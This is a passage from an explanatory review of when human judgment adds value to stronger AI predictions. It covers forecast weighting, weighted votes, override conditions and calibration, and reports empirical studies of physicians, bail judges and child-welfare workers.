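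Another shortcut is to estimate each forecaster's accuracy but ignore the correlation. Clemen (1989) reports in *Combining forecasts* that Newbold and Granger recommended this after weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly.

Neither shortcut is safe when an AI is clearly better than the human. Elliott's forecasters mostly had similar error variances, and a plain average is the best weighting for two equally accurate forecasters, whatever the correlation. A plain average is far from the best for the pair in the table. Ignoring the correlation would give the human a weight of 0.2 in every row. That weight is ideal if the errors are uncorrelated, but it raises the error variance to 1.12 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.31 at 0.8.

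Errors are also usually positively correlated. Of the 1,229 pairs of forecasters that Elliott examined, only one had negatively correlated errors, and few had correlations below 0.4. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* describes attempts to prompt language models into making errors that offset those of human forecasters, but only one of the 12 combinations of prompting strategy and task turned a positive correlation negative. Correlation is also a problem for people who combine the estimates in their heads. In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own counts the evidence they share twice.

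When the best weights are uncertain, some forecasters pull them towards equality. If the AI is clearly stronger, it makes more sense to pull the human's weight towards zero. If the true best weight for the human is positive, a smaller positive weight still improves on the AI's estimate alone, but one more than twice as large as the best weight makes the result worse.

Even a well-estimated weight can go out of date. If the company in the first example starts showing its managers the model's forecast before they make their own, the correlation between their errors may rise from 0 to 0.5, and a weight of 0.2 on the managers will then make the combined forecast worse than the model's alone. Other changes can increase the best weight on the human. Hendry and Clements show that after a sudden shift in the economy, a forecast that another had encompassed can become the better of the two. Suppose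 a new competitor triples the standard deviation of the model's errors, from 1 to 3, while the managers, who have heard about the competitor, stay at 2. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the managers rises from 0.2 to 0.69.

The company can learn the new weight only as outcomes arrive, because a method that updates its weights from past errors can't use a forecast's error until the period it covers has passed. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) deals with this delay. The wait is short for next month's sales, but for loans that may default within five years, the company could take years to notice that the weights are wrong. If it had stopped asking its managers for forecasts, it would have no recent record from which to estimate new weights.

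## Yes-or-no decisions: when the weaker judge should prevail

Combining two sales forecasts can improve accuracy because one may be too high and the other too low. Errors in yes-or-no answers cannot cancel out in this way. A tumour is either malignant or not, so when the AI and the human disagree, only one of them is right.

Giving probabilities does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the AI puts the chance of malignancy at 70% and the human at 90%. A compromise of 80% is worse than the human's figure if the tumour is malignant and worse than the AI's if it is benign. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proves that in any yes-or-no case, no rule that stays between the two inputs can beat the better of them. Nobody knows in advance which input is better, but a rule can still outperform the AI over many cases if it favours the human's input when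 that input is better.

### One vote against one vote

The argument that a weaker human has nothing to add is at its strongest when each side casts a bare vote. Return to the AI that is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the human who is right on 800, with independent errors. Assume also that "yes" and "no" are equally common, and that each judge is as reliable on one as on the other. The best rule then always follows the AI, so the human adds nothing. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the general calculation. If the better judge is right with probability p and the weaker with probability q, the best rule scores

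pq + p(1 − q) = p.

The weaker judge's accuracy cancels out of the calculation. Siding with the human in every disagreement loses 100 cases however the errors overlap, so the errors don't need to be independent here.

The result depends on treating "yes" and "no" alike. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 patients have a disease, and a doctor detects it in 64% of them while raising a false alarm for only 4% of the healthy. The doctor's overall accuracy is still 80%. The doctor catches 32 of the 50 sick patients the AI misses, but wrongly flags 18 of the 450 healthy patients the AI correctly clears. A rule that accepts the doctor's "yes" over the AI's "no", but never the reverse, therefore gets 914 cases right, compared with 900 for the AI alone.

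### Weighing the votes

With more than two voters, a group needs a way to weigh them. The economists Nitzan and Paroush found the best one in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which considers groups such as a firm's three department heads, who share a goal but differ in ability. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the rule, a voter who is right with probability p gets the weight

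log(p / (1 − p)),

and the group takes the side with the larger total. The fraction is the odds that the voter is right, such as 9 to 1 for an AI at 90%. When errors are independent, the odds from several votes multiply, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The rule assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and that the group knows each voter's accuracy.

An AI that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a human who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, so one such human can't outvote the AI. But two who agree have a combined weight of 2.77 and should overrule it. In 1,000 cases, both humans will oppose the AI about 100 times. They will be right in 64 of those cases and wrong in 36, so following them raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8%, even though each human alone is less accurate than the AI.

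Weaker judges can help when stronger ones disagree. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman consider five independent judges, two who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right only 87.7% of the time, less often than either stronger judge alone, but suitable weights raise the group's accuracy to about 92.7%. With those weights, the three weaker judges together carry less weight than one stronger judge, but their majority decides the cases where the stronger two disagree.

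The two humans at 80% have little margin, because two at 75% would only tie with an AI at 90%. An employer would need records of about 250 cases per person to tell 80% from 75% with reasonable confidence. Overruling a stronger AI, at 99%, would take four unanimous humans at 80%, and their votes would raise the score only to about 99.25%.

The assumption that errors are independent is a bigger problem. Berend and Kontorovich call it the only truly restrictive assumption, because the balance of "yes" and "no" is easy to estimate. If the two humans' errors are independent, they will both be wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases. If they are both wrong in more than 75, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.22, letting them overrule the AI does more harm than good. Two doctors from the same training programme could easily both be wrong more often than that. Showing people the AI's answer first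 may also make their errors less independent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors resembled the model's more closely when they had assistance.

A single human can also improve on the AI's accuracy if it is possible to tell which cases the human judges more accurately. Suppose the human is right on 98% of one half of the cases and 62% of the other, which averages 80%, and anyone can tell which half a case belongs to. The AI is right on 90% of each half. The human's vote has a weight of 3.89 in the first half and 0.49 in the second, compared with 2.20 for the AI's vote in both. Following the human in the first half and the AI in the second gives an accuracy of 94%, so this one human adds more than two humans whose accuracy is always 80%.

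### When an override pays

In most workplaces nobody adds up weights. A reviewer sees the AI's answer and decides whether to replace it. Campagner and colleagues derive the condition under which this helps, for cases where the AI is more accurate than the human and any answer they agree on stands. The final score is then

AI's score + good overrides − bad overrides.

Overriding the AI on a yes-or-no decision corrects an error if the AI was wrong and introduces one if it was right. Synergy therefore occurs if and only if the AI is wrong more often than right in the cases where the final decision follows the human against it. Campagner and colleagues call this condition Human Correction. The existence of broken-leg cases is not enough to meet it, because people must also recognize real ones more often than they override the AI over imagined ones.

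In the example with independent errors, the human is right in 80 of their disagreements with the AI and wrong in 180. Insisting on their own answer every time would produce a net loss of 100 correct decisions. To add value, the human must be more than 2.25 times as likely to insist when right as when wrong. If they insist on 60% of their correct answers and 20% of their wrong ones, they make 48 good overrides and 36 bad ones, a net gain of 12. If they instead insist on 30% of their wrong answers, the bad overrides rise to 54, a net loss of 6. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same human would have to be about 25 times as likely to insist when right as when wrong.

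A reviewer who usually chooses correctly between their own answer and the AI's can still score lower than the AI alone. Researchers often aim for "appropriate reliance", which Campagner and colleagues define as accepting the AI's correct advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting its wrong advice more often than accepting it. Suppose the reviewer accepts the AI's answer in 110 of the 180 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own in 50 of the 80 where only the human is right. This meets both conditions, but the reviewer has wrongly overridden the AI 70 times and rightly overridden it only 50 times, so the final score is 880, below the AI's 900.

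The condition counts all errors equally. If a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy, changing the AI's "no" to "yes" reduces total harm as long as the human is right more than one time in 11. A hospital could then reasonably keep a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy.

People also occasionally reject an answer that both they and the AI first gave. Campagner and colleagues extend their result to cover this. For people to add value, their good overrides minus their bad ones must then exceed the number of agreed correct answers they make wrong minus the number of agreed wrong answers they correct. Clinicians in one small X-ray study made 16 agreed answers wrong and corrected ten, but gained far more from their other overrides.

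These results follow from counting and require no assumptions about how people think, so they apply to any workplace that meets the conditions. An organisation can use them to decide what to count, but not to distinguish good overrides from bad ones in advance.

### Why confidence is an unsafe guide

Following whichever judge is more confident can be less accurate than following the weaker judge alone. This can happen even when both judges give calibrated probabilities, meaning that when one of them says 70%, the answer turns out to be "yes" in 70% of those cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers every fixed rule that turns such probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. It shows that the only rules that never do worse than the least accurate judge are those that always follow the same judge, except when another judge is completely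 certain.

The 64-case example below uses the construction in their proof. In each row, each judge gives the first figure in half the cases and the second in the other half.

| One judge's probability of "yes" | The other judge's | Cases | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 54 | Always no |
| 10% | 60% | 6 | Always yes |
| 0% | 60% | 4 | Always no |

Both judges are calibrated. Each says 10% in 30 cases, of which three are "yes", and 60% in five cases, of which three are "yes". Working alone, each answers "no" at 10% and "yes" at 60%, and is right in 59 of the 64 cases. Following the more confident judge gets only 58 right. In the middle row, one judge says 10% and the other says 60%. Because 10% is further from an even chance, this rule gives "no" and is wrong all six times. Averaging the two probabilities gives 35% in that row, which leads to the same six errors.

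Someone with a record of both judges' past answers would notice that the correct answer is always "yes" when one says 10% and the other says 60%, and would get all 64 cases right. Calibration across all of a judge's cases doesn't guarantee calibration in the subset where the other judge gives a particular answer, which is the subset that matters when they disagree.

Suppose a doctor is 95% confident in each of 1,000 yes-or-no judgments, and 950 of them are correct. The AI agrees with 940 of the judgments, all of which are correct. The doctor is right in only 10 of the 60 cases where they disagree, so anyone who overruled the AI because of the doctor's 95% confidence would usually be wrong.

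Complete certainty is different, because when a calibrated judge says 100%, the answer is always "yes", whatever the other judge says. Peng and colleagues suggest an arrangement close to Meehl's proposal for broken legs, in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious errors. But people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so an organisation would still need to check how often their overrides are right.

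The theorem shows that any rule of this kind can fail, but not that failure is common. For squared error, by contrast, averaging is guaranteed to do no worse than the worse of the two judges. Peng and colleagues name two things that make yes-or-no combinations work elsewhere: independence between the judges, and learning from past cases how their answers are related. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* adds a third, negatively correlated errors, which allow a decision-maker to construct rules that guarantee an improvement.

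Calibrated confidence can also be useless for deciding which answers to check. For example, an AI might say it is 90% sure of every answer and be right 90% of the time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI confidence failed to separate right answers from wrong ones in some of its datasets, even where it was well calibrated on average. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) suggests making the model "human-aware", so that its probabilities carry information about what the human is likely to predict.

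### Regions where the human is better

An organisation can look for kinds of cases that people handle better, instead of relying on confidence. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide cases into groups, with a fixed average error for the human and for the AI in each group. They assume that the combined error in each group lies between the human's and the AI's. Synergy is then impossible if one party is at least as good as the other in every group, or if the human has the same influence in every group.

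The second result is consistent with the sales example, where a constant weight on the managers' forecasts improved on the model because the two errors partly cancelled within each case. Donahue and colleagues assume that errors can't cancel this way, which makes sense when the final answer must be either the human's or the AI's. If a reviewer can choose well within a group, the group contains different kinds of case and needs to be split further.

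In their illustration, doctors and an AI grade disease severity from 0 to 5. In all three scenarios, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the AI by 0.5. Patients are of two equally common types, and each pair of figures below gives the value for the first type, then the second.

| | Doctors' error | AI's error | Weight on doctors | Average combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
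| Scenario 2 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Scenario 3 | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In Scenario 1 the doctors trust themselves on the wrong patients, and the combination is worse than either party alone. In Scenario 2 they trust themselves mostly on the right patients, but they don't do so consistently enough to beat the AI, though perfect selection would have reduced the error to about 0.43. In Scenario 3 the doctors are no better at choosing, but they and the AI differ more on each type of patient, so the same imperfect choices produce synergy.

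Combining the human's and the AI's judgments can help even when both find the same cases difficult. Donahue and colleagues give another example in which both do worse on the first type of patient, as they might with blurred images. The doctors' errors are 1.48 on the first type and 0.02 on the second, and the AI's are 0.53 and 0.47. The weights from Scenarios 2 and 3 again give a combined error of 0.45. The doctors are worse overall but nearly perfect on the clear images, where the AI still makes mistakes.

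Misplaced trust can quickly use up the gain. Return to the human who is right on 98% of one half of the cases and 62% of the other. Following them in the first half gains eight percentage points over the AI there, but following them in the second half loses 28. If the human decides all of the first half and a random 29% of the second, the whole gain disappears. An allocation rule can prevent this, provided that someone can identify the right group. (Systems that learn such rules from data belong under "Trials of rules that decide who decides".)

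Combining human and AI judgments can also be unfair. Under the same assumptions, a combination that outperforms both parties cannot reduce the error for every group compared with the unaided human. If it did, the AI would have to be better than the human in every group, and synergy would be impossible. In Scenario 3, the error for the second type of patient rises from 0.35 with the doctors alone to 0.46 with the combination. If the groups correspond to race or sex, improving average accuracy could mean more errors for people whom the doctors had served well.

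### Error correlation as a shortcut

Measuring the correlation between the two judges' errors would be easier than searching for groups. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a threshold for this correlation. Using a statistical model of both judges' confidence, it concludes that a rule based on their answers and confidence can outperform both judges only if the correlation is below the threshold.

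Guo and colleagues' formula is unsuitable for a strong AI and a weaker human. They state that it is exact only for judges who are barely better than chance and whose signals are equally variable. For accurate or very unequal judges, the threshold also depends on how well confidence tracks correctness. For an AI at 90% and a human at 80%, the formula gives a threshold of 3.1, but no correlation can exceed 1. Confusingly, Guo and colleagues also write in their plain-language summary that nearly perfect judges need almost uncorrelated errors, even though their simplified threshold rises with accuracy.

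The general direction is more believable. Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 pairings of people and AI models that had sorted images into 16 categories. Pairs below the predicted threshold gained 4.2% on average, while pairs above it did not gain significantly. Lower correlation probably creates more opportunities for synergy, but an organisation should not use this formula to decide that a particular human has nothing to add.

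### What the human adds to what the AI already has

How useful a judge is alone can be a poor guide to how useful they are alongside someone else. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes the standalone value of information, which is how much it improves decisions for someone with no other information, from its marginal value, which is how much it improves them for someone who already has some. The paper applies this distinction to the AI's value for a human, but it also applies in reverse. The human's potential added value is the marginal value of their judgement to someone who already has the AI's answer. The ratio of marginal to standalone value can be anything from zero upwards.

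The paper's example of a high ratio is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The AI and a doctor each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If doctors treat only patients who are more likely than not to have the disease, one flag never leads to treatment, so each judge has no value alone. When both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1%, so the doctor adds a great deal to the AI. Among a million people, using the AI alone would leave all 1,000 sick people untreated, while treating those flagged by both would reach 490 of them, along with about 100 healthy people.

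At the other extreme, an expert and an AI may read the same X-ray and notice the same things. Either would be valuable alone, but using both is almost no better than using one.

Even when the marginal value is high, people can lose it by misusing their information. For some common measures of error, including squared error, the paper shows that the realised gain equals the marginal value minus a penalty for misuse. The paper focuses on a form of misuse called correlation neglect, in which people double-count evidence they share with the AI.

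Suppose a shadow on a scan makes a tumour four times as likely as not, while the patient's history, which only the doctor knows, reduces the odds by a factor of six. The correct odds are 4 to 6, or 40%, so the answer should be "no". The AI has also seen the shadow and reports 80%. If the doctor treats this as fresh evidence, the shadow is counted twice and outweighs the history. The doctor then gets odds of 16 to 6, or 73%, and wrongly answers "yes".

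The paper measures the effect of overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has, in a model where people estimate a number. The table gives the expected squared error for two levels of overlap when the AI's information is twice as precise as the person's, and the person's is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand.

| Overlap | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double counting | Person with AI, best use |
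|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| 45% | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.331 |

The AI outperforms the person by the same margin in both rows. At 20% overlap, the person still adds value despite double counting, but at 45% the potential gain is tiny and double counting turns it into a loss.

When the person and the AI have the same starting knowledge and 20% overlap, the AI does better alone once it is more than about three times as precise as the person. At 45% overlap, the limit falls to about one and a half times, and at 75% or more, synergy is impossible however strong or weak the AI is. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that the range for synergy narrows in the same way for classification decisions, and that people who partly recognise the overlap double count less.

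In the number-estimating model, a person who used the AI's answer perfectly would always add value, however strong the AI became, as long as they knew something it did not. The AI eventually does better alone only because the error from double counting outgrows what the person contributes. Training people to recognise shared evidence, or designing the AI to show which parts of its evidence are new to them, could therefore keep them useful alongside a stronger AI.

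## What past decisions reveal

Whether people can improve on an AI depends on the cases where they disagree with it, and many organisations already have records of such cases. Researchers have used these records to look for signs that people could add value because they know something the AI does not. They have also checked whether people's overrides made decisions better or worse in practice.

### Swapping decisions between matching patients

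Alur and colleagues designed a statistical test called ExpertTest, which detects private information by comparing cases with identical AI inputs. Suppose a doctor sees two such patients, admits one to hospital and sends the other home. The admitted patient then needs urgent treatment, while the other recovers without any. Both decisions were right, and swapping them would have made both wrong. A doctor who knew only the AI's inputs could get one such pair right by luck, but over many pairs would get about half of them the wrong way round.

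The test has four steps:

1. Pair up past cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the experts' errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the experts' two decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin-tossing many times, and find the share of shuffled records with fewer errors than the real one.

If almost none of the shuffled records are more accurate than the real one, luck is a poor explanation for the experts' accuracy. Formally, the null hypothesis is that the outcome Y and the expert's decision Ŷ are independent given the inputs X. The test doesn't require a model of how experts think or a specific algorithm to compare them with. A clear rejection means that the experts' decisions contain information about Y that no algorithm could get from X alone.

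Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Emergency physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard risk measure, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, can guide that decision. It runs from 0 to 23 and depends on nine facts, including blood pressure, haemoglobin level and whether the patient has fainted. A patient counted as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition. The table compares the physicians' decisions with rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

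| Who decides | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed hospital | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule is right for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the physicians, but no hospital would want to use it. It would have sent home about 410 patients who needed hospital care, whereas the physicians sent home about 15. The physicians were trying to miss as few seriously ill patients as possible, and accepted many needless admissions to do so. The rule that misses about as few of these patients as the physicians did, admitting anyone with a score above 0, is slightly less accurate than they are. Guidelines also allow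 patients with a score of 1 to go home. That rule is harder to rank against the physicians because it would have missed roughly 15 more patients who needed hospital care but avoided about 190 more needless admissions.

ExpertTest avoids this difficulty. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs. In 956 pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions didn't change the number of errors, because both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44, swapping raised the number of errors 42 times and lowered it twice. Physicians who were guessing would have matched the decisions to the right patients in about 22 of the 44 pairs, and their chance of doing so in at least 42 would have been less than one in ten billion. The physicians' caution can't explain this result, because each of the 44 swaps either added one missed patient and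 one needless admission or removed one of each, so it doesn't matter how a doctor weighs the two kinds of error.

The physicians evidently knew something that the nine inputs left out. Alur and colleagues suggest, for example, that a physician might know that a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score does not include blood thinners, and the patient's electronic record may not list them, but a physician can ask the patient about them.

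However, the result applies only to those nine inputs. An AI that read the whole medical record might find the blood thinners there, along with much else that the physicians noticed. The missing information might not concern individual patients. If one of the three hospitals treated sicker people and admitted more of them, the test would detect that too. The study is a good reason not to replace emergency physicians with this score, but only weak evidence that physicians would add anything to a modern AI.

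A negative result also doesn't show that experts have nothing to add, because the test needs a lot of data. With only 100 pairs, five swaps raised the number of errors and one lowered it, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A hospital with fewer records could have tested equally perceptive physicians and gotten a negative result.

### Audits for an AI with many inputs

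Matching becomes harder as the AI uses more inputs. Many patients share the same nine coarse facts, but no two have the same medical history or chest X-ray. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not scale well to such cases.

One way round this is to match cases on the AI's final answer instead of its inputs. A positive result then means that the experts would add something to that AI's answers. It no longer shows that they have private information, since they may be making better use of what the AI also received. The source of their advantage hardly matters to an organisation deciding whether to keep its experts today. It matters more for how long the benefit will last, because if the experts are only using the same information better, a better AI could close the gap without new data.

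Another way is to fit two statistical models to past cases, one that uses only the AI's answer and one that also uses the person's, and compare how well they predict new cases. This is close to a test for encompassing (see "Combining two numerical estimates"). Blattberg and Hoch (1990) used a similar approach in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*. They studied five business forecasting problems and set out a method for separating managers' intuition from what a simple database model could already predict. In all five, the model and manager together outperformed either alone. On average, the combination explained nine percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two did alone, a 16% improvement, which implies a rise from roughly 56% to 65%.

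This is a large gain, and Blattberg and Hoch checked it on data they had not used to fit the combination. But they chose simple models, which left managers plenty to add. They also assessed weighting the two equally, as in the paper's subtitle, *50% Model + 50% Manager*, but equal weights would be a poor default for a manager working with a much stronger AI.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, extend the idea to decisions and to written reports. They define the value of a human's judgement as

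best score using both answers − best score using the AI's answer alone.

The "best score" is what an ideal decision-maker would achieve after learning from past cases how the answers relate to the outcome. The human's potential added value is how much this score improves when the decision-maker sees the human's answer as well as the AI's. Because the ideal decision-maker already corrects the AI's known biases before seeing the human's answer, the human gets no credit for offsetting them.

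Guo and colleagues applied this measure to chest X-rays. They trained five image models to predict the results of two blood tests used to detect heart problems, then compared the predictions with radiologists' written reports on the same X-rays. For all five models, the predictions and the reports each added information to the other. The comparison does not show whether the radiologists saw more in the images or knew more about the patients. The radiologists had not been trying to predict the blood tests. A statistical model made those predictions using their reports as an input, the division of labour Sawyer recommended in 1966.

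Guo and colleagues also analysed data from an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. After people saw the AI's prediction, their judgements contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the prediction itself. They also made too little use of clues in the videos, such as a flickering face.

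### Bail judges and missing outcomes

Records of past decisions often don't show whether people were right to override an AI. Suppose an algorithm gives 100 defendants the same low risk score and recommends releasing them all before trial. A judge releases 60, of whom six miss a court date or are rearrested, and jails the other 40. If 20 of those 40 would have missed a court date or been rearrested had they been released, the judge has shown some skill at identifying the riskier defendants. If only four would have, the judge has done no better than chance. The court's records are the same in both cases, because they don't show what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

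Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. An employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed, and a bank never finds out whether people it turned down would have repaid.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes for bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic American city, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason. They overrode it in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention.

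The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges dealt with similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score. The share of those released who missed court or were rearrested is therefore close to what it would have been if everyone in that group had been released, including people whom stricter judges would have jailed. Angelova and colleagues fitted a line through the judges' results and extended it to the point where a judge releases everyone. They repeated this for a range of risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at any release rate.

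They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in how many people to release will match it, while one who differs in which people to release will do better or worse, depending on which is right. The comparison therefore separates skill from caution, unlike the accuracy figures for the emergency physicians.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. On average, human discretion raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although the margin of error on that figure is wide. Among the defendants whom judges actually released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. If the city had released everyone, the estimate is 14.7%.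 (There would still have been more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.)

These results depend on extending the line correctly. Without random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could only have assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The main finding held when they extended the line in several other ways, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society in case the judges were concentrating on preventing serious crimes.

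The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. This was probably not luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. The judges who outperformed the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities than it did.

The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that included details such as the circumstances of the charge, signs of mental illness and whether the defendant was homeless. To measure how judges used these details, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated their decisions using only the original algorithm's inputs. The stronger judges outperformed their imitations, so whatever else they were responding to helped.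 The weaker judges did worse than their imitations and would have made better decisions if they had ignored everything outside the algorithm's inputs.

The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges emphasised mental health, drug use and financial resources.

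It would be hard to let only the stronger judges override the algorithm, because they are difficult to identify. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges did, and for similar-looking defendants. Experience, political affiliation and legal training did not predict which judges were stronger, though former police officers were less likely to be. Even with more than three years of data, most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the stronger ones reliably.

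Overrides also reveal less about what judges know than they seem to, because a judge may follow a recommendation for reasons other than believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm may find the decision easier to defend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) similarly found, in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed. A fall in overrides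 therefore doesn't show that judges have learned when to trust the algorithm.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues, in their study of bail, cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. That result matches the pattern for bail, although comparing managers cannot show whether a particular override was a mistake. They also cite a study of treatment for an irregular heartbeat, which found that many doctors' departures from the guidelines were no better than random. However, doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to take medicines according to guidelines, perhaps because they know when the guidelines do not fit.

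### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The bail algorithm was working as intended, but a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a fault that gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people notice when an algorithm goes wrong. The county's hotline workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, the algorithm has helped them by using public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that the software had been filling in some inputs incorrectly, often with zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

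The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed scores. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. There, the software labelled some cases as mandatory investigations, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

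The workers also seem to have been right to distrust the low scores. Among the families they investigated with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency later offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Selective labels limit this evidence, because nobody knows how many uninvestigated families also needed help. The decision to offer services is also another official's judgement, which may be mistaken.

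The workers could catch these errors without special insight because they had access to the same public records as the algorithm, and those records were still correct. They had also learned to do the job before the algorithm existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether newer staff would do as well. The study shows that people can add value as a safeguard against malfunctions, which a head-to-head test of a properly working AI would not detect. It does not measure whether workers improved on the algorithm when its scores were correct.

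Workers may also know things that the algorithm does not. In a randomised experiment with a different child-protection tool, *Better Together?* (2025) found that workers and the tool did better together. The agency had deliberately given the tool only the family's history, leaving workers to assess the current allegations.

### Doctors who may not have read the advice

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to an online urgent-care clinic run by the Cedars-Sinai hospital group in Los Angeles. Patients first answered about 25 questions from an AI, which also read their medical records and suggested a diagnosis, tests and treatment. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the final decision. Experienced physicians later rated the AI's suggestions and the treating physicians'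 decisions.

The raters judged the AI's suggestions optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67%. They preferred the AI's suggestions in 21% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 11%, and rated the two equally in the rest. These results alone do not establish that the physicians saw the AI's advice and made it worse.

But the physicians may never have seen the AI's suggestions, because they had to scroll down the page to reach them and nobody recorded whether they did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, called this its "major uncertainty", according to ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care in Virtual Urgent Care*. A physician who never scrolled down made an independent decision rather than overriding the AI. If most physicians never scrolled down, the study is closer to a head-to-head comparison in which the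 physicians had the advantage of talking to the patient. It cannot show how well physicians judge an AI's advice.

The ratings are more useful as a case-by-case tally, which most head-to-head studies leave out. The table shows the approximate share of visits in each group.

| | Physician's decision optimal | Physician's decision not optimal |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's suggestion optimal** | 58% | 19% |
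| **AI's suggestion not optimal** | 9% | 14% |

Always choosing the better of the physician's and the AI's decisions would have produced an optimal decision in about 86% of visits, at most nine percentage points more than the AI alone. There was much less room for improvement on the most serious errors. The AI made a potentially harmful suggestion in about 13 visits, and the physician's decision was also potentially harmful in about eight of them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a second opinion may be least independent when the errors are most serious.

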